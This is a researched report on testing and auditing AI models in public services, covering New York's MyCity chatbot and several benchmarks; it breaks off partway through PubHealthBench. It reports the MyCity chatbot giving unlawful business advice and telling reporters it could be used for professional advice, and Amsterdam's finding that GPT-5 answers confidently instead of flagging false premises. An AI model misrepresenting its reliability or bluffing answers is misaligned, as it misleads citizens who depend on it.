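# Open testbeds and independent audits for foundation models in public services

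## What do testbed, audit and standard mean, and why do public services need them?

Foundation models are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be put to many uses. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Governments now use such models to answer citizens' questions, summarise case files and process claims. To find out whether these services are accurate and secure, researchers and officials have borrowed tools from engineering and accounting. A testbed is shared infrastructure (data, software, computing and rules) for running the same tests on many models or services. An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported judgement. A standard is a written set of requirements agreed by a recognised body. New York City's experience with a single chatbot illustrates all three terms.

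### The MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City added a chatbot to its MyCity website to help small businesses with local rules. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) announced it together with a plan for the responsible use of AI. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about running a business.

The chatbot's errors became public the following March. For *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked it questions that an owner or a landlord might ask and compared the answers with the law. According to its answers, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash and employers could take a share of their workers' tips. City law forbids the first two, with a narrow exception for small buildings, and labour law forbids the third. Rosalind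 Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot herself and was told that a landlord may lock a tenant out. The Markup reported that one reporter once got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who separately asked the same question all got the wrong one.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The city added a notice telling visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and the answer was yes. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to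 The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### The basic terms

Microsoft's service supplied the model, but a shopkeeper on the MyCity page was using a *system*, which included the model, the city's web pages, limits on which topics it would discuss, a disclaimer, a feedback form and the staff who reviewed the questions. Here, "service" means the same system from the user's point of view. *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), an evidence review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, divides the supply chain further, into data, computing power, model developer, host, application developer and user. A different organisation may be responsible for each layer, so someone told only that "the AI" failed won't know whose work needs fixing.

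An *evaluation* is any planned measurement of what a model or system does. The Markup ran a small one when it had ten people ask the same question. A single try barely counts as an evaluation. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) typed "sewer backup" into the new AI search in New York's 311 app and did not get the right answer. The fault was worth reporting, but an error rate can't be calculated from one try.

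A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Markup would have had a benchmark if it had kept its questions fixed, asked lawyers to agree on the correct answers (*reference answers*) and put the same questions to other cities' chatbots. A *testbed* would add software to run the questions, computers to run it on, people to keep the answers current, and rules about who may enter a system and who sees the scores.

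An audit differs from an evaluation in its criteria and its verdict. MyCity was also audited. The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, examined the whole programme, including the chatbot, for its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors took their criteria from the technology office's policies and also consulted published frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The comptroller's staff count as *third-party auditors* because they neither built nor used the chatbot, although they work for the same city. They asked the chatbot twice whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line. It first replied that it had no information, but the second time it gave a detailed answer.

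The technology office disputed the findings and put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%, dividing by the number of prompts it had "recorded". The auditors recalculated the figure for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The two also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 (71%) gave a thumbs down. The office preferred a figure of about 2.25%, which is close to those 50 divided by the more than 2,200 questions asked in the period. That calculation counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. The auditors' 71% has a weakness too, since annoyed users may be more likely to rate answers. The auditors also acknowledged that their test results did not generalize to all of the chatbot's answers.

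A standard could have settled the arithmetic in advance by defining what counts as a question and what counts as correct. The city did have a written rule for speed, under which pages should respond in under three seconds on average. In the office's own tests, the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. The office replied that this was a "complex" transaction with a limit of 30 seconds, and the auditors answered that clicking on a button is a simple one. A numerical requirement therefore also has to state what it applies to. For correct answers, the auditors could cite no numerical requirement, only NIST's general advice that AI systems should be reliable and consistent.

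*Conformity assessment* means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard, and *accreditation* is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do that checking. The Markup's reporters didn't need accreditation to type questions into a public web page, but if a city cancels a contract over a failed test, the supplier will ask who ran the test and what qualified them to do it. *Assurance* is the broader work of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and it includes testing, audit and certification.

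### How a model can pass and the service fail

The distinction between model and system has measurable consequences. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,097 multiple-choice questions from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. They gave ten models a web search tool and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right options out of eight. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

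For every question a model got wrong, the researchers then switched search off, gave the same model the official page containing the answer, and asked again. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of these answers were still wrong, depending on the model. Logs of the original run show that, averaged across models, the model had never searched in 34.5% of failures and had searched without finding the right page in another 37.6%, a total of 72.1%. By subtraction, in roughly a quarter of failures the model had found the page and still answered wrongly, though it answered correctly when given that page alone.

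So the same model that got questions wrong as a search assistant would have answered them almost perfectly if given the right document. The setup around a model can also improve its results. Mistral Large 3, for example, scored 32% without search and 55% with it. These scores are for models from late 2025 and early 2026 and will soon be out of date, but the gap between the two ways of testing matters more here than the ranking.

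The test design makes the models look better in the second round than they would on real enquiries, which are messier. Each question had to be answerable from a single page, and an AI model had drafted it from quotations on that page, so giving a model the page comes close to giving it the answer. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes a MyCity answer that correctly stated the rule on reporting tips but wrongly concluded from it that employers may keep a portion. Better search would not have fixed that error. Evaluators therefore have to test the finished service to learn whether it works, and its parts to learn where it fails.

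### What sets public services apart

Companies get a crude but automatic test of quality when customers leave. Public services largely lack this test, which is one reason to test them deliberately. A passenger who gets bad advice from an airline can book with a competitor next time, but a restaurant owner in Brooklyn has only one city government and one set of local rules on cash. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. The Markup quotes him as saying, "That can't happen to government." The investigation into the city's own chatbot appeared the same month.

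The law also fixes the right answer, which makes testing easier than it is for a task like writing poetry. A tester can look up whether a shop may refuse cash. But the law varies by place and changes over time. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy on their benchmark fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, the kind a city chatbot has to answer. They suggest that models see less local material in training, but they did not test this.

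Applying the law correctly includes treating people equally. The New York City Comptroller's staff found that the MyCity chatbot gave a useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not when the phrase was "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" in lowercase could also change an answer. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording may most affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. An average test score would not reflect this problem unless the test included questions phrased the way these people ask them.

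Finally, a public body must be able to explain a decision to the person it affects, who may appeal against it. MyCity's chatbot only gave information, so it made no decisions that could be appealed. It is less clear whether automatic checks in the childcare application on the same website would count as decisions. New York State rules make the local social services district solely responsible for deciding who is eligible. The technology office read this as ruling out automatic checks of a child's age and a family's income. The auditors thought that software could warn an applicant of a likely problem so long as it did not block the application or make the final decision. A test of such a tool has to establish whether its warnings are accurate and whether an official still decides and can give reasons. In a briefing that accompanied its review, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists ways in which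 public bodies differ from private customers, including greater needs for transparency and explanation, higher standards of robustness and more sensitive data.

### What "open" can mean

Sensitive data complicates the demand that public testing be open, and "open" can mean several separate things. *Open participation* means that any developer, agency or researcher may enter a system or propose a test. *Open software* means that anyone may read and run the testing code. *Open data* means that the questions and reference answers are public, and *open results* means that the scores and judgements are public.

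A project can have some of these without the others. Liu and colleagues published their code and their questions. The comptroller published the audit's findings and the technology office's objections, but not a complete set of test questions that another city could reuse. The technology office kept weekly reports on the chatbot's accuracy, and the dispute over the 95% figure became public only because auditors asked for those reports.

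Once test questions are published on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without improving the service. Researchers call this *contamination*. One defence is to use *sequestered data*, which the tester never shows to developers. Real case files must often stay private anyway, to protect the people in them. A testbed can still be open to everyone and publish every score while keeping its questions private.

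### Where the proposals came from

In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, published ten months before the release of ChatGPT, Huang (2022) proposed a federal testbed for AI that US agencies buy and use to serve the public. It would examine the robustness and security of systems ranging from simple rule-based programs to models that learn from data. Tina Huang, who managed policy programmes at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggested housing the testbed at NIST because of the agency's work on measurement and its experience with other testbeds. Staff would include lawyers, ethicists and anthropologists as well as engineers.

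Under the plan, an agency would submit an information packet with each model, describing its purpose, designer, training data and the sources of that data, and the groups of people it affects. A team would then choose tests for that particular model and write a "report card" covering the methods, the results, the ways the model could malfunction and advice on monitoring it after launch. Huang explicitly rejected a uniform set of tests, arguing that uses differ too much. The proposal is therefore closer to a staffed laboratory than to a testbed in the sense used here, which gives many systems the same tests so that buyers can compare them. It doesn't estimate the laboratory's cost or set any consequence for a bad report card. Because the scheme was federal, it also would not have covered a city's chatbot.

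Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute called for compulsory audits in October 2023, the month New York announced its chatbot. The institute had reviewed the literature, held two expert roundtables and commissioned a study of UK law. It found that civil servants were already using tools such as ChatGPT informally, while authorised use was limited to demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept. It urged public bodies to ask first whether an older tool or a human employee would do the job better.

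The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing recommended that government mandate independent third-party audits for all foundation models in the public sector, whether bought or built in-house. It argued that audits would expose the systems to proper scrutiny, and that a mandate would give companies a financial reason to undergo them, which would help a British auditing industry grow. The briefing spends only one paragraph on this and doesn't specify the criteria or who would pay. It also refers only to auditing models, and an audit of Microsoft's model alone would have missed any problems with the city's choice of pages, topic limits and disclaimers.

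New York City has since put a related demand into law. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), legislation passed in 2025 requires a city Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools that city agencies use, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in July that the budget contained six positions for it, but had announced nothing further by August. A follow-up state audit found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, so the office will first have to identify the tools it must examine.

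## What should a test for public administration measure, and what have such tests found?

Once a city has listed its AI tools, it must decide what to test them for. A caseworker's tool has to follow a set procedure, treat applicants alike and stay within a budget. General benchmark scores, such as marks on exam questions, are almost useless for judging how well a model does these things.

### Criteria from public administration research

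In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) set out what a benchmark would need to measure before a public body could rely on it, then looked for benchmarks that qualify. They considered only tests of *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as web browsers and databases. The criteria come from seven established theories about automation, bureaucracy and digital government, though the team refers to six criteria but defines and scores five.

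A benchmark should be *process-based*, meaning that it divides work into tasks that each produce a useful result, with later tasks depending on earlier ones. For example, an official who misreads a payslip in a benefit claim will then calculate the wrong amount and send the wrong letter. A test that supplies correct inputs at each step and scores the steps separately does not measure how such an error spreads.

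The tasks should also be *realistic*, both individually and as a mix. Officials spend only a small part of their time making decisions. Researchers who study failed systems, including the one behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. The tasks should also be *specific to the public sector*, meaning that governments do them or that they carry the same strict duties of fair procedure and record-keeping.

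Finally, the benchmark should report *cost* and *fairness* as well as accuracy. Agents that do the same job can differ in cost by orders of magnitude. Measuring fairness means comparing results across groups, such as people of different ages or ethnic origins. Whether to demand equal results or a minimum standard for everyone depends on the use, so Rystrøm and colleagues checked only whether a benchmark measured fairness.

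These criteria are meant to improve *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice test on housing law might be used to measure how well a model advises tenants. But real tenants don't supply four possible answers, and they may leave out the fact that decides the case. A model could score 95% on the test and still advise tenants badly. Adding questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't fix this problem.

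### How the screening worked

The team searched a preprint archive and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences for papers about agents and benchmarks, and used a language model to classify 1,304 of them. For most criteria, the model wrote a sentence of analysis and then answered yes, no or unknown. To check its answers, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, two people per paper. They discussed disagreements and rewrote definitions over three rounds. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

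| Criterion | Agreement among people | Agreement of people and model | Share people accepted | Share the model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public-sector-specific | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reports cost | 0.64 | 1.00 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Reports fairness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 8.8% | 9.1% |

These percentages come from the checking sample, which the team chose to include rare types of paper, so they do not describe the literature as a whole.

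The model labelled three times as many papers process-based as the people did. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this leniency strengthens their main result, since a lenient screener is unlikely to overlook a complete benchmark. That argument holds for the process and realism criteria, but the model was stricter than the people on public-sector relevance, so it may have rejected relevant benchmarks. Its instructions also excluded healthcare, which many countries run as a public service. Because the team revised the instructions until the model agreed well enough with the human labels, agreement on other papers may be lower.

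No benchmark met all the criteria. Of all the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither. Only one reported both, so at most one could have met all the criteria, even if the model made mistakes on the others. Fairness is rarely reported partly because most researchers who measure it build a benchmark for that purpose alone. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector. Their subjects included court decisions, climate finance and shipping traffic.

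A benchmark can fail this screening and still be useful. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest using the criteria to judge how much a public body can learn from a score, and they name WorkArena, a test of routine office tasks, as informative even though it isn't about government. Their result is a problem mainly for an agency that wants an AI agent to handle a whole procedure and hopes to find an existing test for it.

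### Benchmarks built from a country's own documents

Researchers have got further with simpler work, where a model answers one question or handles one document at a time. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used the British government's website, gov.uk, as their source. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, is a project of the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit. It contains about 22,000 questions of the kind citizens ask about policies and services, with machine-generated reference responses, and covers every subject on the site. Each entry also includes a persona, a short description of the person asking. The team ran 11 models on it. (PubHealthBench does something similar for British public health guidance.)

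The breadth is useful for an agency whose callers may ask about anything from passports to pensions. But the team derived the questions from official pages, and people rarely phrase their questions the way officials do. Small differences in wording can change a chatbot's answer, as they did with MyCity. Majithia and colleagues have not yet tested models that can search the web, or questions in Welsh, although gov.uk is available in Welsh. They plan to add both.

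*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed benchmark of this kind. The team built it at the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, after seeing public bodies choose models because of press coverage or the maker's nationality. It tests 39 models on ten German-language datasets. Three criteria measure performance in summarising documents, answering questions about a supplied text and identifying a document's topics. The others cover what the team calls governance: unsupported statements, energy use, the openness of the provider, and political knowledge and values. Most of the models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers, which matters to ministries that cannot send documents to an outside company.

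### From a document to a score

MÖVE scores models on summarisation using four datasets: 850 EU laws, 1,530 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 40 texts typical of what ministry staff read, and 1,530 publications from a federal ministry's website. Every document has a reference summary. Specialists wrote the summaries of the 40 texts for the benchmark. For the ministry publications, the MÖVE team used the short description from the web page where each document appears.

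Each model receives the document with a brief instruction in German. If the document is too long for the model, the software cuts off the end. Four measures then produce the score:

- BERTScore compares the two summaries word by word, using numerical representations of each word's meaning in context.
- SemScore does the same for each summary as a whole, so the order of the sentences matters less.
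- Factual correctness relies on an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, which splits both summaries into separate claims and checks which claims of one the other supports.
- German proportion is the share of a model's summaries that are in German, since some models lapse into other languages.

If a model's summary makes ten claims and the reference supports eight, its precision is 0.8. If the reference makes twelve claims and the summary covers six, its recall is 0.5. Factual correctness is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The two unsupported claims may well be true. The judge compares the summary only with the reference, not with the original document, so a correct detail missing from the human-written reference counts as an error.

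The four measures have equal weight, and so do the four datasets:

summarisation score = average over datasets of (BERTScore + SemScore + factual correctness + German proportion) / 4

GPT-4o Mini scored 0.770 on this scale. At least 99% of its summaries were in German, which gave it nearly full marks on that measure, so the other three measures (two of similarity and a claim count) must average just under 0.70. The combined score is useful only for comparing models and has no everyday meaning, such as the percentage of summaries that were correct.

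Even as a comparison, the test has weaknesses. The ministry publications average about 23,000 words and word-like units, and their reference summaries average 91. To score well, a model has to pick the same few points as whoever wrote the web page, so a summary that serves a reader better might score worse. Summary length also affects the rankings. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, ranked first on factual correctness and SemScore but 16th on BERTScore. Dalerci and colleagues traced such gaps to wordy summaries, which BERTScore penalises but the claim-based measure does not. Six of the 39 models wrote summaries more than three times as long as the references.

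### How firm the rankings are

Mistral Large 3 scored highest in summarisation with 0.780, one hundredth of a point ahead of GPT-4o Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4. Dalerci and colleagues published several tests of whether such differences are meaningful, which is unusual for a benchmark.

To measure the effect of chance, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from each dataset, with some documents appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. In summarisation, no other model's interval overlapped with that of Mistral Large 3. In question answering, 16 models including the leader were statistically tied, as were seven in topic extraction. Of the 38 pairs of neighbours in each ranking, the intervals separated seven in summarisation, two in question answering and one in topic extraction. Most places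 in the rankings are therefore close to arbitrary, though the gap between the top and the bottom is real.

The uncertainty such an interval should cover depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes a model's score on the questions in a test from its expected performance on new questions. If a model gives fixed answers to 72 questions and gets 80% right, 80% is its exact score on those questions. As an estimate for new questions of the same kind, the figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 72), or about 4.7 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. With 4,710 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. MÖVE's question-answering datasets have these two sizes, with 72 questions on administrative documents and 4,710 on German Wikipedia articles. The smaller set is closer to a ministry's work but gives a less precise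 estimate.

A buyer usually wants to know how a model will perform on new questions, and often on new kinds of document as well. MÖVE's intervals allow for different questions from the same datasets, but not for a different dataset. Its 72 administrative questions come from nine documents, and another 129 come from the official question-and-answer pages for three laws. A model that gets one question about a law wrong is likely to get others about that law wrong too, so the uncertainty about its performance on a fourth law is larger than the number of questions suggests. Results can also vary greatly with the material. In the summarisation tests, Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two of the four datasets and 27th on the Swiss court decisions.

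The wording of the instruction also affects scores and rankings. The team gave 15 of the models three versions of the request to summarise EU laws, from a bare instruction to one that specified four sections. The median model's scores on its best and worst versions differed by 0.034, more than three times Mistral Large 3's lead. This test left out the German proportion, so the scales differ slightly. More detailed instructions raised scores on average, but some models gained more than others, and some shifted by as many as seven places in the ranking. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.68, which means that about 84% of pairs of models kept their order when the wording changed. The strongest and weakest groups of models did not overlap under any of the three versions.

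The scores also depend on which AI model acts as judge. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each mark the same 200 answers for every measure that uses a judge. By convention, an alpha above 0.67 counts as acceptable agreement. Factual correctness just passed that level for question answering, at 0.68, but reached only 0.55 for summaries. The lowest alpha was 0.42, for a measure of how easily irrelevant text misleads a model. Switching judges changed the scores much more than repeating the marking with the same judge. GPT-4o Mini was especially strict about whether an answer stuck to the supplied text. It gave the lowest mark of the three on 90% of samples and rejected some answers that were identical to the reference. The team points out that human markers often disagree about as much, but a buyer still needs to know that another judge could have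 produced a different ranking.

GPT-4o Mini was also one of the models being tested. The team checked whether judges favour their own answers and found no statistically significant effect. But the check used only 40 of each judge's own answers per measure, so it could have missed a small bias, and many of the rankings depend on small differences.

### Why no single model wins

Across the whole benchmark, the lead passes from model to model.

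| Criterion | Leading model | Result | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Mistral Large 3 | 0.780 | Clear leader, but with one wording and one judge |
| Question answering | Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.704 | Statistically level with 15 others |
| Topic extraction | Gemma2 9B (Google) | 0.671 | Statistically level with six others |
| Keeping to the supplied text | Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 0.83 | The judge is strict |
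| Energy per query | Teuken 7B (OpenGPT-X) | 0.647 Wh | An estimate, for a model weak at the tasks |
| Openness of the provider | Apertus 70B (Swiss AI) | 38 of 42 | Counts published information only |
| Knowledge of party positions | DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini | 67.1% | Always answering "agree" would get 47.5% |

Better quality can require much more energy. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.010 higher than GPT-4o Mini but used an estimated 27 times as much energy, at 57.8 watt-hours per summary compared with 2.12. However, OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o Mini, so its energy figure rests on a guess. Gemma2 9B is a better-documented compromise, with the fifth-best average over the three tasks. It used 0.773 watt-hours per query, while DeepSeek R1 used 40.6.

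The tasks also reward different kinds of output. Topic extraction calls for about five keywords, and a model that returns a long list loses marks even if the list includes the right words. Mistral Large 2.1 led in question answering but came 28th in topic extraction, where its output was 21 times too long. A firmer instruction or a length limit might fix that in a finished service, so the low score partly reflects how well the model followed the required format.

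An overall ranking would have to weight its criteria, and the right weights depend on the buyer. GPT-4o Mini had the highest average score across the three tasks, but it was statistically tied with nine other models. A ministry that must keep its files on its own computers can't use it, because OpenAI does not offer it for download.

A buyer could rule out some models at once. Smollm 1.7B wrote only 39.6% of its summaries in German, and EuroLLM 1.7B wrote 45.8%, although its makers designed it for European languages. Size is a poor guide to quality among small models, which ranged from near the top to the very bottom, while larger ones were more consistently good. Providers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were barely more open than the rest. Their models averaged 27.6 out of 42 for published information, compared with 26.3 for the others. A European maker does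 not guarantee local knowledge either. A follow-up paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), compared models' answers with 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties. The best models came from China and the United States, and even they were wrong about a third of the time.

The same buyer could not conclude that the model in third place is better than the one in sixth, or that a chatbot built on either would give citizens correct answers. In the question-answering test, the team gives each model the text it needs, so the test doesn't cover the search that a real service depends on. The researchers also ran many of the downloadable models in compressed form and switched off optional safety filters where they could, while an agency might do neither. MÖVE doesn't yet cover security, fairness between social groups, longer conversations or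 agents, though the team plans to add them all. MÖVE does well on public-sector material by the criteria of Rystrøm and colleagues, but it would fail on fairness and on linked tasks.

MÖVE's attempt to measure models' support for the German constitution shows that even careful work can lack construct validity. The researchers had each model write contributions to an imaginary talk show about eight constitutional values, such as human dignity and freedom. Two classifiers, an AI judge and a smaller model trained on German political statements, labelled each text as for, neutral towards or against the value. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 0.976 with the AI judge, among the highest results, and 0.621 with the other classifier, among the lowest. If both classifiers are meant to measure the same thing, at least one is failing to do so. A high score is also hard to interpret,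 because a text that weighs arguments on both sides counts as neutral and scores lower than plain praise. The tentative finding that European models score highest on most of these values comes from the second classifier and is too weak to guide a purchase.

### How Amsterdam turned values into metrics

MÖVE's criteria were chosen after talks with ministries and other public bodies. The City of Amsterdam documented that step more fully. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city asked its staff what mattered and then looked for a way to measure each of those things in Dutch.

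An advisory board of nine included project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire. Six gave inclusion the top mark and five gave it to factuality. In a survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, however, quality and factuality scored far higher than inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues suggest that users may be less aware of the wider risks, though they did not investigate this. They used the survey mainly to check that they had missed nothing important, so the choice of values depends largely on a few experts, and a different board could have produced a different benchmark.

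When the board later discussed factuality, members said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it admits what it doesn't know. The team therefore made honesty a separate criterion. No Dutch test for honesty existed, so the team wrote 530 prompts that a model ought to question or decline, for example because the premise is false or essential information is missing. The honesty score is the share of prompts where the model acknowledges the problem, according to three AI judges whose marks the team checked against human ones.

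The team took "inclusion" to mean that a model should respond consistently whatever a person's sex, origin or other protected characteristic. They tested this with ambiguous questions, which show whether a model falls back on stereotypes about age or disability, and with simulated hiring decisions, which show whether the model favours candidates of one gender or country of origin. They measured sustainability as electricity use on a single type of processor, and cost as the price of a thousand prompts. They rated openness about training data as open, described or closed.

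In interviews with 18 staff members, even technical people could not say what a score on a well-known benchmark meant for their project, and some admitted that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest number. The public overview therefore shows factuality and honesty on a five-step scale. The scale hides small differences, which is often right, but it can hide too much. Almost all of the 31 models landed on step 4 for simplifying official Dutch, so the scale barely helps anyone choose a model for that task.

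As in MÖVE, no model leads on everything. Better models usually cost more, and GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per prompt as GPT-4o Mini. The more expensive models were not less biased. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score of all the models (0.76) but the lowest honesty score (0.14), while its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Mistral Large 3 also scored lower on honesty than the older Mistral Small 24B (0.21 against 0.41).

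Samson and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers, but they did not test this explanation. They also ran models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and GPT-5 might recognise more false premises with reasoning on. The warning still applies to a city that plans to run GPT-5 at these cheaper settings. A test of factuality alone would have ranked GPT-5 first and would not have shown its tendency to answer when it should not.

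Several of the metrics are only distant proxies for the values. The factuality score comes from English-language tests of general knowledge, reasoning and common misconceptions, 100 questions each, which GPT-4o translated into Dutch. None of them concerns Dutch administration. For summarisation, the team used machine-translated news articles and BERTScore. Most models, including the small Phi-4 Mini, reached step 5, while GPT-5 reached only step 2. GPT-5 may summarise badly in this set-up, or it may just write in a style unlike the reference summaries, and the score is not enough to determine which. On bias, the overview covers four characteristics, while the city recognises sixteen protected grounds. Samson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a good result on such tests carries over to fair treatment in fraud detection or benefit claims.

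Buyers can compare models' energy use within MÖVE's table or within Amsterdam's, but not across the two. For EuroLLM 9B, MÖVE gives 0.809 watt-hours per query, while Amsterdam's figure works out at 0.006 watt-hours per prompt, more than a hundred times less. MÖVE estimates energy from a model's size and the length of its output, while Amsterdam measured the electricity its hardware used. This difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Dalerci and colleagues compared their estimates with measurements in 31 test runs and found a typical ratio close to 1. The worst estimates were about nine times too low, in runs where models read long documents and wrote very little. Differences in output length and in how many prompts a processor handles at once may account for much of the rest. For OpenAI's closed models, MÖVE fills in assumed sizes, and Amsterdam leaves the energy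 column blank.

### Do the scores date too quickly to be useful?

By the time a public body has read a benchmark, invited bids and signed a contract, newer models are available. The models in MÖVE came out between December 2023 and December 2025, and the paper appeared in June 2026. The follow-up in August reported on the same 39 models. Neither the German nor the Dutch paper covered the newest models on offer at the end of 2026. If models keep getting better, an old score is at best a lower limit on what a buyer can expect.

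Dalerci and colleagues reply that MÖVE is a "living benchmark", with a public website where they add models and criteria. The effort looks manageable, since the three performance tasks took 601,618 queries and an estimated 1,564 kilowatt-hours for all 39 models, or about 15,400 queries and 40 kilowatt-hours per model. Writing good reference answers takes the most work, but they can be reused. Amsterdam limited its tests to between 100 and 1,000 items each to save energy, because a difference of one percentage point rarely changes a city's decision.

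Amsterdam's honesty results also weaken the assumption behind the objection. If newer models can be worse than older ones at admitting ignorance, a buyer cannot assume that a new model will score at least as well as last year's. Rapid change is therefore a reason to repeat the test with every new version, including when a supplier replaces the model in a running service.

Updating a test also creates problems. The model that marks the answers becomes outdated too. MÖVE uses GPT-4o Mini, from July 2024, and a replacement would mark more strictly or more leniently. The team would then have to re-mark the older models' answers to keep the table consistent, which is possible only if it has stored them. Reference answers go out of date whenever the law changes, so Majithia and colleagues plan to re-collect their gov.uk material periodically. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old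 ones, so a higher score next year might reflect easier questions rather than better models. Running a few of the same models on both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

Sixteen models are already tied at the top in MÖVE's question answering, and testing stronger models on the same questions could increase the number that tie. Dalerci and colleagues find this useful because a buyer can choose among the tied models by energy use or openness without losing quality. That is sound advice if the questions are hard enough to expose the failures that matter in the buyer's service. Otherwise, the tie hides those failures, and the benchmark needs harder questions as well as newer models.

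## What can health, benefits and education share, and what must each test for itself?

Specialists need to write the harder questions, and they work in separate departments. An epidemiologist can mark an answer about measles vaccination and a benefits auditor can mark one about deductible medical costs, but neither could reliably mark the other's test. If every department built a whole test programme alone, however, each would pay for the same software and repeat the same mistakes. Departments could instead divide the work into two layers, a shared layer for tests that suit any public service and a sector layer for tests that depend on a sector's own rules, the harm a mistake can do there and reference answers that only its specialists can supply.

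### Tests that every service needs

Five kinds of test look easy to share. To test plain language, a tester asks ordinary readers to explain an answer's instructions in their own words. To test minority languages, the tester puts the same questions to the service in two languages and compares the shares of correct answers. To test accessibility, the tester checks whether someone can finish a task with a screen reader or with a keyboard alone. To test privacy, the tester types an invented name and illness into one conversation and looks for them in other conversations. To test logging, the tester asks a question and then has the agency produce its record of the exchange, including the model version and the documents it retrieved.

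Researchers at Rutgers University reviewed 56 websites for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those supported Spanish, according to the university's *Online barriers food assistance study finds SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots*. The same check for basic failures would work on a hospital's or school's website.

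Some shared tests still need a specialist's help. Comparing accuracy in two languages requires reference answers, and a simplified rule can be easy to read but wrong. In SNAP, people who are elderly or disabled can deduct certain medical costs from their income. If a chatbot shortens this to "you can deduct medical costs", the answer will score better on a readability test even though it is wrong. Departments can share the software and procedure for such tests, but each has to check the content for itself.

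### Public health: the same questions with and without options

The UK Health Security Agency, the government body that deals with infectious diseases and other health threats, has built a test from its own guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, PubHealthBench, which has 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 official documents, covering ten subjects including vaccination, radiation and food safety. The team split the documents into sections and kept those that contained a recommendation. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then wrote two questions per section, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. Further automatic checks removed questions that looked faulty.

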